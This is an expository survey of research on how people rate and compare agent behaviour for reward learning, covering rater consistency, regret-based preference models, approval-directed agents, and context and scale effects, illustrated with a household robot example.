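Raters who agree completely on how to score a success can still disagree on how to score a failure. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, had 36 people watch a robot play the card game Set and score each of its choices from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). The player looks for three cards that are either all the same or all different on each of four features: number, shape, colour and fill. Each board had 12 cards and exactly one correct trio.

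A wrong trio can be close to correct because it contains one or two cards from the correct trio, or because its cards satisfy the rule on some of the four features. The researchers scripted the robot's choices over eight boards so that these two kinds of closeness varied separately. They showed raters the correct answer but did not tell them how to award points. They also told raters that the robot would not learn during the session, so raters had no reason to adjust their scores to its response.

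Correct choices received an average score of 9.87, with little variation, while wrong choices averaged 4.20 and varied widely. For each rater, Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the score from the number of correct cards and the number of features satisfied. On average, the formulas explained 84% of the variation in a rater's scores, so most raters applied a fairly steady rule, though the rule differed between raters. Seven people gave weight only to the features, nine only to the correct cards, and 20 to both.

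The experiment was also a small test of whether people make allowances for difficulty. Before watching the robot, the raters tried each board themselves and scored its difficulty. These scores had almost no correlation with the scores they gave the robot (0.01), so the raters do not seem to have been more generous on boards they found hard.

To see how these rules would affect learning, the researchers used each person's formula to score robot choices on 10 million simulated boards, reduced to eight cards each. They trained a separate neural network on each set of scores, then tested it on 1,000 new boards by having it pick the trio with the highest predicted score. The networks found the correct trio 62.9% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 100%. Guessing among the 56 possible trios would succeed about 1.8% of the time. Raters who knew more about machine learning, artificial intelligence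 or the game did not produce significantly better teaching formulas.

Georgiou and colleagues report a result for each rater's formula but do not compare the three groups, so the experiment does not establish whether credit for cards or credit for features teaches better. The two kinds of credit could plausibly differ because a network can count the satisfied features from the three chosen cards alone, but to count the correct cards it must first work out the answer to the whole board. Both rules give the top score to the same trio, since only the correct one has all three cards and satisfies all four features. A network could therefore fail even though its rule ranked the correct trio first, because most of the scores it trained on were for wrong answers.

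### Outcomes and decisions

If the robot runs the unreliable dishwasher and the kitchen happens to come out clean, the outcome is worth 9. The decision was still poor, because the dishwasher averages 4.5 and washing by hand gives 5. An owner who judges outcomes will prefer this lucky run to a careful hand wash that broke a plate, while an owner who judges decisions will prefer the hand wash.

Most methods that learn rewards from comparisons assume that people judge outcomes, and more exactly that they tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far its decisions fell short of the best available:

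regret = the sum over the clip of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

The stars mean that the agent behaves perfectly afterwards. An action's regret is its advantage with the sign reversed, measured against perfect behaviour instead of the agent's usual behaviour. Running the dishwasher has a regret of 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 whether or not it floods the kitchen, and washing by hand has a regret of 0.

The two accounts can also make different predictions when luck plays no part. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape lowers the total reward of the second clip, while the coming crash has not yet lowered that of the first, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, whereas the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second.

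To test the models on people, the researchers taught participants the rewards in a delivery game, expressed in dollars, and showed them pairs of short clips to compare. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. The regret model predicted the answers best, with an average error of 0.57, against 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for a coin toss. These errors correspond to giving the chosen answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50% respectively (geometric means), so even the regret model left much of what people did unexplained. Both models led to near-optimal behaviour when they had plenty of comparisons to learn from, and the regret model did so more often when comparisons were few.

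Interpreting ratings as regret means assuming that the rater imagines perfect behaviour from then on, but a rater may expect much less of the agent. For example, an owner who sees the robot carrying a tall stack of plates would rate the state highly if they think the robot is sure-footed, and poorly if they don't.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested whether such beliefs affect judgements. One group of participants first watched a video of a self-driving car obeying the rules, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips in which both cars drove legally, one faster and the other more cautiously. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and included only answers given with extreme confidence.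 People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

A rater who overestimates an agent's ability can lower its performance. Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a map with cliffs and sometimes acted at random. When half its actions were random, feedback from a simulated rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 from a rater who expected no random actions. The second rater favoured routes near the cliffs, and the agent often fell off. But when only a tenth of the agent's actions were random, feedback from the rater who expected none led to the higher return, 3.11 compared with 1.47 from the rater who knew the true rate.

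### Approving of an action

In the essay *Approval-directed agents* (2014), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that predicts how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The agent does not add up rewards over time, so the overseer's rating has to account for an action's later consequences. This moves much of the planning from the agent to the person.

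This removes some of the problems with state ratings. A robot that never adds up approval gains nothing by dirtying the kitchen to clean it again. If the robot can predict the ratings with certainty, only their order matters. For example, an owner who knows the odds would rate running the dishwasher 4.5 and washing by hand 5. Squaring these ratings gives 20.25 and 25, so the robot would still wash by hand.

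The drawback of rating actions is that the owner's mistakes about the world enter the ratings. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that the dishwasher works nine times in ten. They would rate running it 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and an approval-directed robot would run the dishwasher even if it had measured the true, lower odds. If the owner had rated the kitchens instead, the robot could have weighted the ratings of 9 and 0 by the true odds and washed by hand. If the owner buys a better dishwasher, the state ratings still apply, but the owner would have to rate the action again.

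MacGlashan and colleagues describe TAMER as a program that learns to predict human feedback on actions and takes the action with the highest prediction, without looking further ahead. They also describe how TAMER can unlearn good behaviour when people praise an agent less as it improves, because it treats feedback as independent of the agent's past performance.

### Changing what people judge

Researchers can also try to bring what people judge into line with the assumption built into the program. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) used the delivery game again and tried to steer participants towards judging by either summed reward or regret. They cite earlier findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system, which suggests that people do not simply report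 fixed preferences.

The researchers first showed each clip's summed reward or its regret beside it, without telling participants to use the figure. Each display moved people's choices significantly towards the quantity shown. This is more a demonstration than a practical method, because anyone who could calculate those figures would already know the reward function.

Training is more practical. In groups of ten, participants learned to calculate either summed reward or regret and practised using it. Both kinds of training changed their choices in the delivery game. When the researchers moved newly trained groups to a spaceship game, training in summed reward still had a significant effect, but training in regret did not. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them. Even so, untrained people's choices in the spaceship game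 fitted regret better than the summed-reward group's choices fitted summed reward.

The learned reward function did not always improve when people's judgements agreed more closely with a model. In the delivery game, training people to judge summed reward led to a worse reward function than giving them no training. The researchers attribute this to limits on what can be learned from comparisons of summed reward.

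The easiest change was to the wording of the question. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers slightly but significantly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on agreement with regret.

A question about a state would need to hold the future fixed. It could ask, for example, how good it would be to have the kitchen exactly like this for one evening, with every later evening unaffected. The wording would need testing, because even a reasonable-looking question can lead people to judge something other than what was intended. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" in a version of the game with an element of chance, hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. The only significant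 shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

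## How consistent ratings are within and between people

Two people who feel the same about a state may still give it different numbers, and one person may give it different numbers on different days. A simple model separates the causes:

rating = a × u + b + e

Here u is the person's underlying approval of the state. The *stretch*, a, sets how widely the person spreads their answers over the scale, and the *offset*, b, sets how generous they are overall. The *noise*, e, changes each time the person answers and averages zero.

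Suppose the owner has a stretch of 1 and an offset of 0, and so rates the clean kitchen 9, the one with the broken plate 5, the dirty one 3 and the flooded one 0. The owner's partner feels the same about all four but has a stretch of 0.5 and an offset of 4, and so, without noise, rates them 8.5, 6.5, 5.5 and 4. Their ratings of the flooded kitchen differ by 4 points, although they feel the same about it.

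A *correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit to a rising line and 0 for no linear relation. The correlation between the owner's ratings and the partner's is 1, because they differ only in stretch and offset, which do not affect it. Noise or a real difference in taste would lower it. When one person rates the same states twice, noise reduces the number of exact repeats, and so does any change in the person's stretch or offset between sessions.

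*Krippendorff's alpha* is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

For ratings on an interval scale, the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same state. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the average squared difference between all pairs of ratings, regardless of state. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For the owner and partner, Dₒ is (0.25 + 2.25 + 6.25 + 16)/4 = 6.19 and Dₑ is 17.28, so alpha is 1 − 6.19/17.28 = 0.64. Unlike a correlation, alpha counts their different use of the scale as disagreement.

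*Standardisation* removes stretch and offset by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out their ratings are. The owner and partner then have identical scores, and alpha rises to 1. But this works only if the raters rate similar states. If the owner rates only the clean kitchen and the broken plate, and the partner only the dirty and flooded kitchens, each person's better state gets +1 and the worse one −1, so the dirty kitchen scores as high as the clean one. Standardisation also moves zero to each rater's average, which matters for a robot that can switch itself off.

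### Asking the same person twice

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested how often people give the same rating when they see the same clip twice. Ninety online workers watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half labelled each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. After 100 clips, they saw the same 100 again without any announcement. Each clip showed a single movement, so the workers were rating actions rather than states.

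The workers repeated 76.3% of their good-or-bad labels but only 25.2% of their exact scores. Counting scores within two points of each other as a match raised the second figure to 77.7%, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference disappears if small mismatches are allowed. But a looser definition also produces more matches by chance. Two random labels would match half the time, and two random scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 would be within two points of each other 40.5% of the time (49 of 121 possible pairs). The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the observed figure minus the chance figure by 100% minus the chance figure.

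| Answer | Observed matches | Matches by chance | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% | 53% |
| 0 to 10, exact | 25.2% | 9.1% | 18% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% | 44% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% | 63% |

On these figures, the conclusion still holds after the correction, and scores within two points do slightly better than labels. The correction's weak point is its assumption that random scores would be evenly spread. Someone who chose at random from only the scores 5 to 9 would match within two points 76% of the time. Most workers used the scale in a balanced way, but some favoured high scores, so a proper correction would need each worker's own spread of answers.

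Two points is also a lot for a robot that needs an interval scale, because the owner's approval ratings for the broken plate and the dirty kitchen differ by only two points.

Something besides noise contributed to the mismatches. Of the 45 people who gave scores, 41 changed their average by more than half a point between the two sessions, 25 of them upwards. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who gave labels. Noise largely cancels over 100 clips, so these changes suggest people's offsets drift even within half an hour.

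Ratings can be more consistent when the scale is coarser and the question is different. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of texts on five-point scales, and later rated some pairs again with the texts in reverse order. For each kind of similarity, 16 to 19 of the 24 repeat ratings matched the original exactly, and none differed by more than one point. However, the annotators were rating similarity rather than approval, and 24 repeats is a small sample.

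Researchers can also detect noise without repeating a question, by including states that have an obvious order. Essink-Bot, Stuifbergen and colleagues (2007), in *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations*, asked people in the Rotterdam area to value six descriptions of ill health. In seven pairs, one description was better than the other in some respects, such as pain or mobility, and worse in none. Anyone who gave the better description a lower value made a mistake, regardless of their stretch and offset.

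Respondents made this mistake in 9.4% of cases on a visual analogue scale, 13.6% when they traded years out of a fixed ten, and 16.1% when they traded years out of their remaining life expectancy. The rate reached 29% for one pair of descriptions. The visual analogue scale had an advantage because respondents had already ranked the states and saw them in that order when they placed them on the scale.

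Questions about a person's whole life give similarly modest results. Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, asked 229 women in Texas how satisfied they were with their lives, and asked again two weeks later. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.59. If the noise is independent from one occasion to the next, this correlation estimates the *reliability ratio*:

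reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

On this reading, about 41% of the variation in answers was noise. For household income the correlation was 0.96. Real changes in people's lives over the two weeks probably explain little of the gap, because answers to single questions about life satisfaction had correlations of only 0.40 to 0.66 after one hour in an earlier study cited by Krueger and Schkade.

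The figure of 0.59 may also be too high. It is based on comparisons between women, so a woman who always ticks a high box out of habit adds to the apparent reliability. Krueger and Schkade point out that errors that persist between occasions inflate the estimate.

### Comparing raters with one another

People who evaluate translations disagree with one another more than with themselves. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected judgements of 800 machine translations from German into English. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared them in pairs. Some translations came up twice, so the researchers could also measure how consistent each student was.

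| Feedback | Alpha between raters | Average alpha within a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Five-point ratings, standardised | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.239 | 0.509 |

The students who compared pairs seemed more consistent with themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few people. For agreement between raters, the only significant difference was the improvement from standardising the ratings. Comparisons cannot be standardised, but they do not need correcting for stretch and offset, because neither changes which of two translations a person rates higher.

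Under the model, about 28% of the variation in standardised ratings reflects views that raters share. Roughly another 12% (0.401 − 0.282) reflects personal views that a rater repeats but others do not share, and the remaining 60% or so is noise. Raters did differ in stretch and offset, but correcting for these differences left most of the disagreement.

Stretch and offset matter more in health valuations. In the Dutch study, Essink-Bot and colleagues found that differences between the health states explained 36.8% of the variation in values, and age group explained 0.2%. People's general tendency to give high or low values explained 11.1%, and their tendency to do so with a particular method explained another 17.3%. A further 8.9% came from people valuing particular states differently, which could be due to stretch or taste.

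Some respondents gave very different values to the same description, which involved some problems with self-care, daily activities, mood and thinking. When respondents traded years from their remaining life expectancy, one group of 27 gave it an average value of about 0.13 and another group of 22 about 0.93. On the visual analogue scale, the same two groups averaged 0.43 and 0.58. A person's offset therefore depended on the method, so a correction worked out for one method would not have helped with the other.

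Essink-Bot and colleagues attribute these patterns mainly to how people use the scales. In the time trade-off, however, someone who refuses to give up years may simply value a long life. Removing that person's offset would then remove a preference along with the error.

### Dropping inconsistent raters

Kreutzer and colleagues also tried removing raters who contradicted themselves. When they kept only the eight most self-consistent of the 16 people who gave ratings, agreement on standardised ratings rose from 0.282 to 0.506. Keeping five of the 14 people who compared pairs raised agreement from 0.239 to 0.391. They chose these cut-offs after plotting agreement at a range of thresholds, so the same cut-offs might raise agreement less with new raters.

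They then trained reward models on the judgements and compared the predicted rewards with an error rate that measures how much editing a translation needs to match a human one. A good reward model's predictions should have a strongly negative correlation with this error rate. The correlation was −0.219 for training on ratings and −0.131 for training on pairs. Without the inconsistent raters, the correlations were −0.234 and −0.126, so a large increase in agreement changed them little.

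Kreutzer and colleagues see the advantage of ratings as evidence that reliable feedback trains better reward models. But they found a similar advantage (−0.257 against −0.131) when a program generated both kinds of feedback from an automatic quality score, without human noise. At least part of the advantage must therefore come from the information in the ratings or how the models learned from them. When the researchers used the reward models to train a translation system, ratings again led to the larger improvement.

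Removing raters can also change the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from two datasets used in research on aligning language models. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent annotators had differed from the others only by random noise, removing them should have had little effect on the averages. Their ratings leaned in a particular direction, though that alone does not show which group was right.

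Raters can also be self-consistent but interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three annotators, one of whom takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and the third practical. All three could repeat their own ratings perfectly and so pass a test of self-consistency.

### Agreement on outrage, disagreement on dollars

The choice of scale can create most of the disagreement between people. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein studied this in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), using lawsuits over injuries from faulty products. American juries in these cases can award *punitive damages*, a sum meant to punish the company, on top of compensation for the victim. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the experiment for a general audience.

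The researchers showed 899 people from the Texas electoral rolls short descriptions of such cases, in 28 versions. On scales from 0 to 6, one group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was and a second rated how severely the company should be punished. A third group named a sum in dollars. The researchers then simulated juries by drawing random sets of 12 answers to each case and taking the median as the verdict. Across the 28 versions, the verdicts of two sets of juries correlated at 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars.

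Sunstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a *modulus*, a reference item with a fixed number, like the light assigned a brightness of 10 in Stevens's experiments. Without one, people who agree on ratios can still choose different units. Jurors may agree that one company behaved much worse than another but have no shared idea of how many dollars a given amount of outrage is worth. A 0-to-6 scale with labels at both ends limits how much people's units can differ, while a dollar scale has no upper limit.

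If this explanation is right, replacing each jury's choice of unit with a common one should improve the awards. To test this, the researchers used the typical awards of the whole sample to fit a formula that converted punishment ratings into dollars. They then compared juries' converted ratings and direct dollar awards with the sample's median award for each case. The converted ratings were closer in 25 of the 28 versions, and in a typical case their error was less than half as large.

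People's ratings agree partly because the scale is limited. Two jurors who both choose 6 may want very different penalties, but they cannot show this on the scale. Sunstein (2024) notes in *The outrage heuristic* that groups who rate a case 4 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million. The size of the unit does not matter for a robot with one owner. When a robot serves several people, a common scale from 0 to 6 treats everyone's 6 as equally strong, and agreement between their ratings is not evidence that this is true.

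Two groups' ratings can also correlate highly when one group gives higher ratings. Men's and women's average punishment ratings had a correlation of 0.97, but women's ratings were 0.37 points higher on average. Averages can also agree much better than the individual ratings behind them, as Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) warn in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, which extends the analysis to environmental issues.

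### What averaging removes

If r is the share of variation that reflects what the researcher wants to measure, and the rest is independent from one rating to the next, averaging k ratings divides the unwanted part by k:

reliability of the average = r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

If raters agree at 0.28, as the students who rated translations did, the average of 12 ratings has a reliability of 0.28/(0.28 + 0.06) = 0.82. The same calculation in reverse, starting from the 12-person juries' 0.87 and 0.89, gives about 0.36 and 0.40 for one person's rating. These estimates are approximate because the juries used the median instead of the mean, but they suggest that individual jurors agreed much less than their juries did. Krueger and Schkade saw a similar gain when they averaged women's reported feelings during each of 22 activities, such as commuting or eating. The averages from the two interviews correlated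 at 0.96.

If all the extra ratings of a kitchen come from the owner, the noise shrinks but the owner's stretch, offset and personal tastes remain. A robot that serves only the owner should keep those tastes, but for a robot that serves the public they are a source of error that more ratings from the owner cannot reduce. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people rated written scenarios on 17 scales used in emotion research. Each person's departures from the consensus in one half of the data correlated at 0.66 with their departures in the other half, so much of the disagreement was a stable personal pattern.

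Averaging over different people is safest when everyone rates every state. The mean ratings of the owner and partner are 8.75, 5.75, 4.25 and 2, which equal 0.75 times the underlying approval plus 2, so they form an interval scale. If their tastes differed, the owner's would count twice as much, because the owner's stretch is twice the partner's. If instead the owner rates only the broken plate and the partner only the dirty kitchen, the scores are 5 and 5.5, which puts the two states in the wrong order. Assigning many raters to each state at random would make such errors less likely.

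To get the benefit of averaging, a researcher should also collect ratings before raters talk to one another, so that the ratings are independent. In a later experiment that Sunstein describes, about 3,000 people gave private judgements and then discussed the cases in groups of six. After discussion, severe groups were more severe than their median member had been, and lenient groups were more lenient. For dollar awards, 27% of groups settled on a sum at least as high as the highest any member had chosen beforehand.

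The average of many people's ratings can be consistent even if those people have no opinion about what they are rating. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 research, in which many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. If a thousand people each pick a number from 0 to 10 at random, their average will be very close to 5 every time, but it will not measure approval of anything.

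Even random errors bias average ratings near the ends of a scale. As Krueger and Schkade note, when a measure has a limited range, its errors must depend on the true value. Suppose the owner's true approval is 9 for the clean kitchen, 5 for the broken plate and 0 for the flood. Each judgement is equally likely to be 2 points too low, exactly right or 2 points too high, but the form allows only 0 to 10. The clean kitchen then gets 7, 9 or 10, which average 8.67, and the flood gets 0, 0 or 2, which average 0.67. The broken plate still averages 5. If a dishwasher leaves the kitchen clean 55% of the time and floods it otherwise, its average true approval is 4.95, so the robot should wash by hand and accept the broken plate. But the dishwasher's average rating is 5.07, so the robot will choose it, and collecting more ratings won't correct the error.

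## How wording, scale and context change ratings

Changing which states a form shows, their order, or the numbers printed on it can change people's ratings even when their feelings about the states stay the same. Asking more people doesn't correct this, because the same form tends to shift everyone's ratings in the same direction.

### The other kitchens in the set

A *context effect* is a change in an item's rating caused by the other items shown with it. The psychologist Allen Parducci set out an explanation in 1965, called *range-frequency theory*. He proposed that people compromise between two habits. One is to place an item according to how far it lies between the worst and best items in the set. The other is to use every part of the scale about equally often, which places an item according to its rank. On a scale from 0 to 10, the theory gives

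rating = 10 × [w × (s − worst)/(best − worst) + (1 − w) × (items ranked lower)/(items in the set − 1)]

Here s is the person's underlying approval of the item, and w is the weight they put on its position between the extremes. The rest of the weight goes on its rank.

If the owner weights the two equally and rates the usual four kitchens, the kitchen with the broken plate gets a rating of 10 × (0.5 × 5/9 + 0.5 × 2/3) = 6.1. Its underlying approval is 5, which puts it 5/9 of the way from the flooded kitchen to the clean one, and it ranks above two of the other three. If the owner also rates a kitchen with an unwashed pan (underlying approval 7) and one with crumbs on the worktop (8), the kitchen with the broken plate is still 5/9 of the way up, but it now ranks above only two of the other five. Its rating falls to 10 × (0.5 × 5/9 + 0.5 × 2/5) = 4.8.

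| Kitchen | Underlying approval | Rating among four | Rating among six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Crumbs | 8 | not shown | 8.4 |
| Unwashed pan | 7 | not shown | 6.9 |
| Broken plate | 5 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Dirty | 3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Flooded | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is enough to change what the robot does. The unreliable dishwasher, which works half the time, has an average rating of 5 in both sets. The robot washes by hand and breaks a plate with the first set of ratings, but runs the dishwasher with the second, although the broken plate is the same. Without any context effect, the broken plate would score 5.6 on this scale, so washing by hand is the right choice.

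Leaving out an extreme state also changes the ratings. If the owner never sees a flood, the dirty kitchen becomes the worst state in the set and gets a 0, while the broken plate falls to 4.2. The same mechanism could lower ratings as a robot improves, because the owner sees more good kitchens and a broken plate ranks lower among them. This could happen even if the owner is not comparing the robot with its past performance.

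### Tests with health states

Bleichrodt and Johannesson designed their experiment with the 172 students to detect context effects. Two groups each rated six descriptions of ill health, four of which were the same for both groups. One shared description involved some difficulty with daily tasks and frequent light to moderate pain. It ranked above two of the other five descriptions in the first group and above three in the second. Its average rating was 0.62 in the first group and 0.71 in the second, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

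The other three shared descriptions had the same rank in both groups, and their ratings did not differ significantly. Changing the severity of the accompanying descriptions had no detectable effect on a description's rating unless it also changed that description's rank. This fits the theory, since the ends of the scale were the same for everyone. If death and full health count as members of the set, the description whose rank changed rose from fourth to fifth out of eight. Its relative rank rose by 1/7, or 0.14, and its rating by 0.10. By this rough estimate, rank had about 70% of the weight, more than in the kitchen example.

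An earlier experiment by Kaplan and Ernst found no significant context effect. Bleichrodt and Johannesson point out that it had only 17 people in each group, which gave it slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10, compared with 98% for their own experiment.

Dutch researchers looked for three kinds of bias on the 20-centimetre thermometer scale. To test for a context effect, they had 112 people value three different sets of health states, and the choice of set significantly affected the values. They then compared 212 people who used the standard scale with 97 who used one with a different label at the bottom, and found no sign that the label mattered. Another 100 people placed the same states on the standard scale and on one without labels, categories or measurement marks, and again the researchers found no sign of an effect. This is some reassurance about labels,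 but the study tested only one alternative label, so other wordings might still change the ratings.

Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee (2001), in *Visual analogue scales, standard gambles, and relative risk aversion*, asked whether the theory could be used to undo the effect. Bateman, Day and colleagues (2007), in *Can ranking techniques elicit robust values?*, describe the set-up. People ranked and then scored nine outcomes of a road accident. Both versions of the task included normal health, death and the same three injuries. Of the other four outcomes, three were injuries without permanent effects in one version, while in the other version three left the victim disfigured or disabled. The three shared injuries kept their order across versions but scored lower in the version with the milder outcomes.

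The correction uses the formula to work back from a rating to the true position. In the kitchen example, a researcher who knows that rank has a weight of 0.5 can subtract the rank part from each rating and double the result. This gives (0.611 − 0.5 × 0.667) × 2 = 0.56 for the set of four and (0.478 − 0.5 × 0.4) × 2 = 0.56 for the set of six. Both are 5/9, the broken plate's true position. The researcher can also work out the weight from the two ratings. It is one half, because the rating fell by 0.133 when relative rank fell by 0.267.

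Robinson and colleagues concluded that the theory may offer a way to correct the scores, but they found no stable relationship between the corrected scores and values from the standard gamble. A robot therefore still could not infer from the corrected scores which risks the owner would accept.

The correction also assumes that the other states rated alongside a state change the number a person reports for it, but not the underlying feeling. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) took this view of context effects, arguing that the distribution of items affects how people turn subjective values into responses. Results from Bleichrodt and Johannesson's students support it, since their standard gamble values for the description whose rating shifted did not differ significantly between the groups.

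There is evidence that context can affect perception too. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference paper, reports an experiment in which people judged how similar colours were without sorting them into categories. The colours' similarities to one another seemed different when 90% of the colours came from one category than when the two categories were equally common. Judging colours is very different from rating approval, but if the other items being rated change how the owner feels about a broken plate, there is no fixed feeling for the formula to recover.

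### The numbers printed on the form

People can give higher ratings on a scale from −5 to 5 than on one from 0 to 10, though researchers often treat the two as interchangeable because both have eleven points. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report a survey in which interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life, on a ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the ladder was numbered from 0 to 10, 34% chose the midpoint or below, compared with 13% when it was numbered from −5 to 5. The averages were 6.4 and 7.3 respectively, after converting both to a scale from 0 to 10.

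People tend to give higher ratings on a scale that starts at −5 than on one that starts at 0. Schwarz and colleagues had 101 students rate either their own success and childhood happiness or their parents', and the effect was no weaker for parents. This counts against the explanation that people simply dislike giving themselves a negative score, which should affect ratings of others less. They think the numbers change what the labels mean. "Not at all successful" suggests a lack of success next to a 0 but outright failure next to a −5.

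A third experiment supports this reading. Twenty-two students saw another person's rating of their satisfaction with their health, and estimated how often that person had visited a doctor in the past month. The average estimate was 2.2 visits when the rating was −4 on a scale from −5 to 5, and 1.0 when it was 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is the same position.

A later test, *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (1994), found the same pattern in judgements of other people. Adults in two German cities rated six politicians by telephone or by post, and every politician received higher ratings on the scale with negative numbers. The effect did not depend on whether people could see the scale.

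Schwarz and colleagues advise researchers to use negative numbers when a quantity has an opposite, and to start from zero when it can only be present or absent. Approval has an opposite, disapproval, which favours a scale from −5 to 5. That scale also gives people an obvious rating, zero, for a state they neither like nor dislike, which matters for a robot that can switch itself off. The drawback is that people with mostly good states to report have only half the scale for rating them. In the German survey, about 85% of people shown the ladder from −5 to 5 chose one of its five positive numbers.

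If a researcher pooled ratings from both forms, a state rated mostly on one form would look better than an equally good state rated mostly on the other.

### One at a time or side by side

Showing each state alone would remove the influence of the other states, but it can also reverse which one people value more. Hsee (1998) compared a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware with a set of 40 that included the same 24, plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. When people saw only one set, those shown the smaller set were willing to pay more, but people who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger set.

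Hsee's explanation is that people who judge something alone rely on features that are easy to evaluate, which may not be the important ones. Anyone can see that broken crockery is bad, but few people know whether 31 pieces is a lot. Hsee (1996), in *The evaluability hypothesis*, had found similar reversals in four experiments with students. In one, participants imagined being music students with $10 to $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary was like new, and the other had a torn cover, which anyone can judge without seeing a second book. A review by Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein covers many such reversals and explains them in the same way.

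Ratings, like prices, can reverse when people judge options together instead of separately. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), a commentary on work by Cass Sunstein, describes people who judged two good causes, one helping dolphins and one helping people. The dolphin cause got a higher satisfaction rating and about the same amount of money when the causes were judged separately, but the cause helping people was well ahead on both measures when they were judged together.

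Sunstein argues strongly against treating side-by-side ratings as the considered ones, because a comparison can draw attention to a difference that would otherwise hardly matter. An owner comparing photographs of two kitchens may mark one down because its worktop is slightly less shiny, although nobody standing in either kitchen would care. The owner lives in one kitchen at a time, which is a reason to trust separate ratings. But the robot has to choose between kitchens, and an owner who rates them separately may give a lower rating to one with 31 good plates and a few broken ones than to one with only 24 good plates, which would penalise the robot for keeping the extra plates.

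### Reading and listening

People can rate the same words differently when they hear them instead of reading them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 points in recorded conversations where a language model had produced two alternative responses. Half the participants read the responses, and half heard a synthetic voice speak them. Participants rated each response from 1 ("terrible") to 100 ("perfect") on a slider that did not show the number. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the researchers had 94 participants.

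Participants saw or heard the two responses in sequence and rated the second about 2.6 points higher. This *recency effect* was similar for readers and listeners. The researchers varied which response came first, so the effect should largely cancel in the averages. It still adds to the disagreement between individuals, because it favours different responses for people who got them in opposite orders.

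Broukhim and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which here estimates the share of variation in ratings due to the responses rather than to the raters and chance. For one person's rating, it was 0.31 among listeners and 0.24 among readers. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised it to 0.81 and 0.74, as the averaging formula in the previous section predicts. Three or four people were enough for moderate reliability by the usual standard. The difference between readers and listeners was not statistically significant.

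Yet the two groups often favoured different responses. The same response had the higher average in both groups for 53 of the 100 pairs, which is not significantly more than expected by chance. Noise explains some of the disagreement, since many pairs were nearly tied and agreement was higher where the gaps were larger. The reliability figures also cover scores for all 200 responses, and the small difference between two responses to the same question is harder to measure. But statistical tests confirmed that the medium's effect on people's preferences varied between questions.

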